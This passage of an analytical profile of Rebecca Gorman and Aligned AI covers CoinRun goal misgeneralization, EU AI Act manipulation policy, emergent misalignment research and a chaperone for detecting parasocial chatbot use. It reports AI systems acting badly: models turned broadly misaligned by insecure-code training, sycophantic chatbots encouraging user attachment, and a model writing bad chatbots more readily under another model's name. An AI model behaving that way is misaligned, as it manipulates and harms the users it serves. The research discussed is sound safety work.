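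The evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal is good. In one level, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. With 50,000 test levels, a gap of 12 points is far too large to be luck in the choice of levels. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one score for each kind of agent, so readers cannot tell how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. They also give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins. Without that score, readers cannot tell how many of the 28% of coins the ACE agent missed were due to its goal and how many were due to clumsy play.

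### From a game to robots and cars

Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" in the press release, and said the benchmark was essential for cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on unfamiliar streets. The experiment supports much less than that, because CoinRun had two plausible goals and researchers had known both since 2021. A street contains many more features that might stop occurring together, and Armstrong said on AXRP that settling on two candidates is a human judgement about which features matter.

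A car also cannot explore 50 examples of an unexpected situation before it responds. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with 25, and that the company was aiming for none, so that a system would find the right goal the first time it encountered a new situation. Kahn pointed out that a self-driving Uber would have needed this ability to avoid killing a woman in Arizona in 2018.

CoinRun also has a simpler fix, which is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find them anywhere in the level. Developers can use this fix only if they foresee what will change and can reward the right behaviour when it does. ACE is meant for changes that nobody foresaw, which would make it more valuable, but CoinRun is a poor test of that because the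 change was known in advance.

Later researchers have continued to work on the training side. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so an agent can score nearly as well as possible while failing on the rare levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines the alternative of minimising the worst regret, the largest gap on any level between the reward the agent earns and the reward it could have earned. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training maximises average reward but not when it minimises the worst regret. In grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the ideal behaviour. Unlike ACE, this approach needs the true reward on the levels that distinguish the two goals.

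No independent replication of ACE is known. Replication would be difficult because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not explain how ACE forms its two candidates. The paper places ACE among "diversification" methods, which train several models to fit the same data in different ways, and its authors knew of no earlier use of these methods in reinforcement learning. Researchers were still studying the problem in May 2026, when *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* appeared.

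### Gorman as chief executive

Armstrong, the chief technology officer, was the company's main spokesperson on research. He wrote the launch announcement, answered most of the questions in March and was first author of the CoinRun paper. Gorman handled customers, investors and much of the press. When a reader of the announcement asked what it would cost to align a language model with 20 billion parameters, Armstrong referred them to Gorman on LinkedIn. Gorman also contributed to the research. She co-wrote the primer and the CoinRun paper, and EnSpire Oxford credits her with co-developing the company's core technology.

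Aligned AI's first named products were two tools for gender bias in language models, which Gorman and Armstrong present in a set of slides, *Measuring and removing bias in AI*. A reader had suggested at the company's launch that alignment would sell better in a package with mainstream concerns such as bias and privacy, and the founders had agreed. The first tool, faAIr, measures bias by changing one word in a prompt and comparing the model's answers. In one example, a doctor yells at a nurse "because she was late", and the model is asked who was late. It gives the nurse a probability of 85% and the doctor 10%. When "she" is changed to "he", the probabilities are 5% for the nurse and 90% for the doctor. The grammar is equally ambiguous in both sentences, so the difference comes from the model's associations. Gorman and Armstrong add that a fair measure must allow for legitimate differences,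 such as which names suit a girl or a boy.

The second tool, EquitAI, changes what a model writes. The slides illustrate this with two versions of a thriller about a Professor Julia who has failed to get tenure. In the version by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a criminal blackmails her and the police save her. With EquitAI, she travels to the Middle East to study a manuscript and takes on a murderous cult. The example shows the tool's aim but does not measure how well it works. The two tools won a prize at the CogX technology festival in September 2023 for mitigating algorithmic bias. EnSpire Oxford lists a third product, ClassifAI, without describing it.

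Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she had funded the company from its founders' own resources and from angel investors. Kahn reported in September 2023 that it had closed an angel round of $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. At that valuation, the investors received about 3% of the company. Because the valuation is based on what a few people agreed to pay for a small share, it is weak evidence of what the whole company was worth.

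Sales are harder to judge because neither *Fortune* article names a customer or gives a revenue figure. Gorman told Lev-Ram in August 2023 that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service", but a modest number of inquiries can overwhelm a very small company, and they may not lead to contracts. Lev-Ram also wrote that Gorman's team was building "an alternative to OpenAI", but in the CoinRun paper, ACE is a method that developers could apply to many kinds of models.

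In September 2023, Gorman told Kahn that a patent for ACE was pending, but whether any office granted it remains unknown. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so this one should have become public by about March 2025 unless the company dropped it. A search has found no record of it, though it might be under an unexpected title or another applicant's name. Profiles of Gorman overstate what is known about patents. The AI Accelerator Institute writes that her alignment methods "have become patents and products", and EnSpire Oxford uses nearly the same phrase.

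When EnSpire Oxford asked Gorman about her mistakes, she said that "not taking full leadership at times slowed us down". She did not say which decisions she meant. She had learned that when she knew what the company needed to do, she had to explain it fully and get everyone to agree. She counted recruitment among her successes, naming Armstrong and Sophia Metz, the founder of Meltdown. She said Oxford had given her a great intellectual environment but had fewer founders and funders than London or Silicon Valley. She also said that some investors had made advances towards her after expressing interest in the company, and that she refused to work with them.

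## Policy work, public speaking and chatbot research, 2022 to 2026

Gorman's policy writing is mostly about the ban on manipulative AI in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act would have banned systems that manipulate people through "subliminal techniques" or exploit certain vulnerable groups, if this could cause physical or psychological harm. In their 2022 paper on manipulation, Gorman, Armstrong, Franklin and Ashton criticised the ban as too narrow. Two articles on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website, then presented this argument to a wider audience.

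### What the draft ban missed

The earlier article, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, starts with recommender systems and the gap between what people click on and what they want, which also appears in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation. A recovering alcoholic, for instance, does not want offers of drinks. The main example is Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. The coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death. The article goes further, saying the coroner ruled that the algorithms were responsible.

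The authors thought the draft banned the wrong technique by targeting subliminal messages, which people cannot consciously perceive. A meta-analysis they cite found that such messages have little effect. Recommenders influence people visibly, by determining which options they see and which ones stand out. This can also change people's habits, and new habits produce new preferences, so a system that learns a user's preferences may change them and then learn from the changed preferences.

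They asked for five changes. The Act should cover techniques that are not subliminal, and it should count any measured psychological difference as a vulnerability if a system exploits it. Companies should have to get informed consent, as medical researchers do, for experiments that materially change people's behaviour. Auditors should look for "sludge", designs that nudge people for the company's benefit. The Act should also recognise harm to a person's time and autonomy.

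The consent rule would apply very widely, because websites constantly compare designs to see which keeps visitors longer. The authors concede that an algorithm that never changed behaviour would be useless, and that it is hard to tell whether a system has informed a user, played on their mood or altered their preferences. They want a "science of preferences" to draw these distinctions. Until it exists, regulators would have to enforce the rule without a way to measure them.

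### Defining manipulation

In June 2023 the European Parliament amended the draft to cover "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and the exploitation of "personality traits". In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) went through the new terms one by one and offered definitions. The other OECD.AI article, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, is a shorter version of that paper.

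Parliament had used "personality traits" six times without defining the term, and psychologists disagree about whether people have five main traits or six. The paper avoids that dispute by proposing "psychological traits", a wider term that would include how suggestible a person is.

"Purposefully" is harder, since it seems to require a purpose, and it is doubtful that software has one. Franklin and colleagues borrow a purely behavioural test. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause the outcome, and benefits from it. It uses a manipulative technique if its training rewards it for changing a person, it aims at that change, and the person is largely unaware of how the system is changing them. They admit that the last condition has exceptions, since a guilt trip can be obvious and still be manipulative.

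They wanted the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour. A system might alter what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, when a regulator looking for distorted behaviour would probably miss the connection. But their definition of a preference includes any automatic sense of liking or disliking, so it would cover the effect of almost any advertisement. It is much broader than the 2022 paper's R, which covers only what a person actually values. Their definition of an informed decision has a similar problem, because it requires "full comprehension" of the information, outcomes and alternatives. Few people meet that standard in ordinary decisions such as choosing a phone contract, whether or not AI is involved.

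Parliament had exempted AI for approved therapeutic purposes if patients consented. The authors feared that companies could escape the ban by writing "therapeutic" into their terms of service, and proposed a licensing scheme.

### What the adopted law says

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The Act met one of the group's main requests but largely left out the others.

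| Request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Cover techniques that are not subliminal | Yes, if "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" |
| Protect preferences as well as behaviour | No, the test is still distorted behaviour |
| Treat psychological traits as vulnerabilities | No, the clause lists age, disability, and social or economic situation |
| Count lost time and autonomy as harms | Not by name, and any harm must be "significant" |
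| Require consent for behavioural experiments | Only for real-world tests of high-risk systems |
| Define manipulation and informed decisions | Not in the Act itself |
| Narrow the exemption for therapy | Partly, the preamble refers to lawful medical treatment |

Parliament had already added the wider range of techniques before the August 2023 paper appeared, and Gorman's group was one of several critics asking for this change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, cites 2023 work by Franklin and colleagues as an example of that criticism, but there is no evidence that the group's argument influenced the legislators.

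Later critics have disputed points that the definitions were meant to settle. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word "purposefully" applies criminal law's idea of a guilty mind to a statistical process. The behavioural test of intent would have answered much of this objection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) complains that the ban covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. This reads the text too narrowly, since the ban also covers non-subliminal techniques, and a distorting effect is enough even if distortion was not the aim. *Beyond Accuracy* is more convincing on harm, finding that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a high bar.

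### The claim that she advised governments

Gorman "has advised the EU, UN, OECD and the UK Parliament", according to the episode notes for London Futurists' *Aligning AI, before it's too late, with Rebecca Gorman* (2023). The notes give no committee, date or document for any of the four.

The OECD claim has the best support, because the two articles appeared on the organisation's website. But each carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own, and contributing an article is less than advising the organisation. One paper was addressed to EU legislators, but there is no evidence that an EU body asked for it or used it. A search of evidence to the UK Parliament found nothing in her name, though she could have briefed members privately without leaving such a record. No published source supports the UN claim.

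The AI Accelerator Institute makes the more modest and easily confirmed claim that she has published papers and articles on what policymakers should consider.

### Talks, interviews and awards

Most of Gorman's public recognition came in 2023. *Fortune*'s editors chose her for the first Founders Forum, a group of entrepreneurs who attended the magazine's Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah that July. Lev-Ram writes that the editors considered each company's potential impact and wanted a mix of places, industries and backgrounds. The events company RE•WORK put her on its list of 100 women advancing AI the same year. The technology publication VentureBeat nominated her for a Women in AI award for responsibility and ethics, but no profile records a win. The AI Accelerator Institute has published her speaker profile for events in Silicon Valley, Boston and Berlin.

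In a 2023 interview on The Dejargonizer, Gorman retold the thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everyone into them. She was more concerned about AI mislearning concepts, the problem her company works on, and she held the people who train the system responsible for it. She said that until an AI can recognise a human being and recognise harm most of the time, people can only limit its power.

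Her remedy was a system that detects when it is in an unfamiliar situation, acts cautiously and asks people a question they can understand. A collapsed-lung detector would point to the chest drain and ask whether that was what the doctor meant by a collapsed lung. A car that detected a possible pedestrian would treat it as a pedestrian until someone corrected it. Such caution can itself be dangerous. In one of her own examples, a car that brakes for everything red, in case it is a stop sign, may cause a crash behind it. She accepted that the system needs some information about human priorities to determine which action is cautious.

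The host compared this to parenting, and Gorman agreed. A child who takes a sibling's sweet and gets hit works out the reason after two or three attempts. The AI of the time, she said, was more like a child who wonders whether they were hit because it was two o'clock or because there was a shadow on the wall.

The London Futurists interview in December 2023 was mainly about the company's bias tools and its CoinRun result. The interview's notes link to a speech Gorman gave at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society, on the motion that AI is an existential threat, but do not record which side she took.

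### Emergent misalignment

By 2025 Gorman's research had moved to chatbots. Early that year she and her colleagues worked on prompt screening, in which a second language model reads each request and blocks unsafe ones before the chatbot answers.

She and Armstrong also looked into emergent misalignment, a strange effect that other researchers had reported in February. Those researchers had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code, and it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The result was worrying, but it also gave some hope, because if one internal feature linked all the bad behaviour, developers might be able to find it and turn it down.

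In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, Gorman and Armstrong argue that the hope was probably misplaced. A chatbot starts as a system trained on huge amounts of internet writing to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to be coherent, helpful and polite. On their reading, training on the insecure code undid some of that later training, so the model behaved more like the original text predictor. It had become less filtered but had not acquired bad aims, so there might be no simple "misalignment feature" to find.

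Two other findings from 2025 count against this explanation. In June, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* reported that a "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect, which is close to what the post had doubted. And in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the original team said they had reproduced the effect in base models. These are raw predictors to which developers have not yet added a chatbot's inhibitions, so they have very few inhibitions to lose. Lost inhibitions may still explain some of what happened to GPT-4o, but they cannot explain all of it.

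### AI chaperones

In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (2025), Rath, Armstrong and Gorman tested whether a second language model, which they call an AI chaperone, could detect a parasocial relationship from a user's conversation with a chatbot. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond. Sociologists coined the term in the 1950s for audiences' attachment to performers, and it now also covers people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

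They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write 30 conversations, each with ten messages from the user and ten from the chatbot. In ten of the conversations, a parasocial relationship develops. In another ten, the chatbot is sycophantic (it flatters or agrees too readily), but no parasocial relationship develops. The last ten have neither. They noticed that Claude was more willing to write a badly behaved chatbot if they called the chatbot GPT-5.

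After every message, the chaperone checks the conversation so far for a parasocial relationship. It runs the check five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Under the unanimity rule, the system would block the conversation or rephrase the reply only if all five answers were yes. The authors chose this rule because they thought a missed warning would only delay detection until the next message, while a false alarm would disrupt a harmless conversation. The chaperone was another version of Claude, Opus 4.1, with no special training for the task.

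| Yes votes needed | Parasocial, blocked | Sycophantic, wrongly blocked | Neither, wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three of five | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One of five | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Under a unanimity rule, the chaperone identified every parasocial conversation and raised no false alarms, taking an average of 2.2 messages. It identified one conversation from the opening message, because the user wrote, "You're the only source I trust now."

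The method also seems at odds with Gorman's statement two years earlier that AI did not understand human concepts, because the chaperone works only if a language model already has a usable concept of something as subtle as parasocial attachment.

### How much thirty conversations can show

A detector that misses quite a lot could still catch ten out of ten. If the true detection rate is q, the chance of catching all ten is q¹⁰. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out any rate that would make this result less than 2.5% likely. Solving q¹⁰ = 0.025 gives q ≈ 0.69, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. The same calculation for no false alarms in 20 harmless conversations gives a false alarm rate between 0% and 17%.

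Longer conversations would make false alarms more likely, because the chaperone could make an error after each message. The majority rule, for example, flagged only 14 of the 200 messages in the sycophantic conversations, but that was enough to block six of the ten conversations. The unanimity rule flagged none of the 400 messages in the harmless conversations, which would not be surprising even if its true error rate were one in 200. At that rate, a harmless conversation of 200 messages would have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked if the errors were independent.

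The interval also assumes that real conversations resemble the test ones, which they probably do not. The authors write that parasocial signs often emerge gradually, yet their examples were recognisable almost at once. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the same idea of what attachment looks like may have shaped both tasks. Nobody took part in the experiment as a user. The title refers to preventing relationships, but the experiment showed only that a model could sort finished transcripts. The abstract more carefully refers to "preliminary evidence".

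The amount of computation is another obstacle, as the paper acknowledges. Rereading a 20-message conversation after every message means processing 210 messages, and five votes raise that to 1,050. The paper suggests using smaller models and stopping at the first "no", since unanimity is then impossible. For an ordinary conversation, stopping early would reduce the total to about 210.

### Later research on attachment

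In *CoMPASS* (November 2026), Singh, Keavney and colleagues had one language model play a user who becomes steadily more attached, and measured whether eight leading chatbots encouraged or resisted this. The four characters begin with ordinary exchanges, such as a student asking a homework question or a recently widowed retiree making small talk. Across 800 conversations, six of the eight chatbots were significantly more encouraging when the user escalated in every way at once than when the user did not escalate.

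This kind of slow build-up would be a much harder test for a chaperone. The transcripts are public, so someone could run one on them. (Singh and colleagues describe the chaperone paper as training a model to flag users' messages. In fact its authors used an existing model, and it read the chatbot's replies too.)

Their results also give a reason to distrust five votes from one model. They had two models score every conversation, and although the scores correlated well overall, at 0.80, they led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. Asking one model five times shows how consistent it is but would not reveal a disagreement between models.

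Another question is when to step in. Singh and colleagues cite many studies that link companion chatbots to loneliness and dependence, but also some in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Some users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. For people like these, a wrongful block could do more harm than the "disruption" Rath and colleagues had in mind.

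### *Demystifying Technology*

Gorman took the subject to a general audience with a podcast, Demystifying Technology. Three episodes appeared in 2025, on 24 October, 1 November and 18 November. The pilot began with a response to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and went on to chatbots' effects on mental health, young users and human relationships. Aligned AI announced the episode as a discussion of AI companionship, "chatbot psychosis" and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

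The November episodes are more about power than psychology. Gorman compares AI with the history of stage magic and argues that companies keep their language models obscure so that the public will see the models as mysterious and all-knowing. She says that corporations are taking on the capacities of states while governments fail to enforce meaningful rules. In the last episode, she calls AI-driven job cuts a myth that may become self-fulfilling, and objects that people increasingly need a private company's device to use essential public services. She thinks the public can still choose which technology it wants.

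In 2023 she mostly blamed the way the industry trains AI, but by late 2025 she also blamed its business motives. The charge of obscurity partly applies to her own company, since ACE is proprietary, although the chaperone paper explains its method openly.

### The position in December 2026

Gorman's last confirmed activity is the podcast episode of 18 November 2025. A week earlier, in its latest known post on Bluesky, Aligned AI suggested that a defensive remark by Altman about OpenAI's spending could be the first sign of trouble in an "AI bubble". The company called Gorman its chief executive that month. No later source confirms that she still holds the position or reports that she has left.

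Aligned AI's most recent known filing at Companies House is a confirmation statement, a yearly check of a company's basic details, dated 28 March 2024. The register then listed the company as active, with an office in Thame, a town east of Oxford. Its latest accounts ran to the end of 2022. The 2023 accounts were due by 30 September 2024 and the next confirmation statement by 11 April 2025. The current register would show whether the company has filed them.

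Armstrong was still working with Gorman in August 2025, when the chaperone paper came out, but the size of the team is unknown. The named products date from 2023, and there is no sign that the company has sold the chaperone or that any chatbot uses it.
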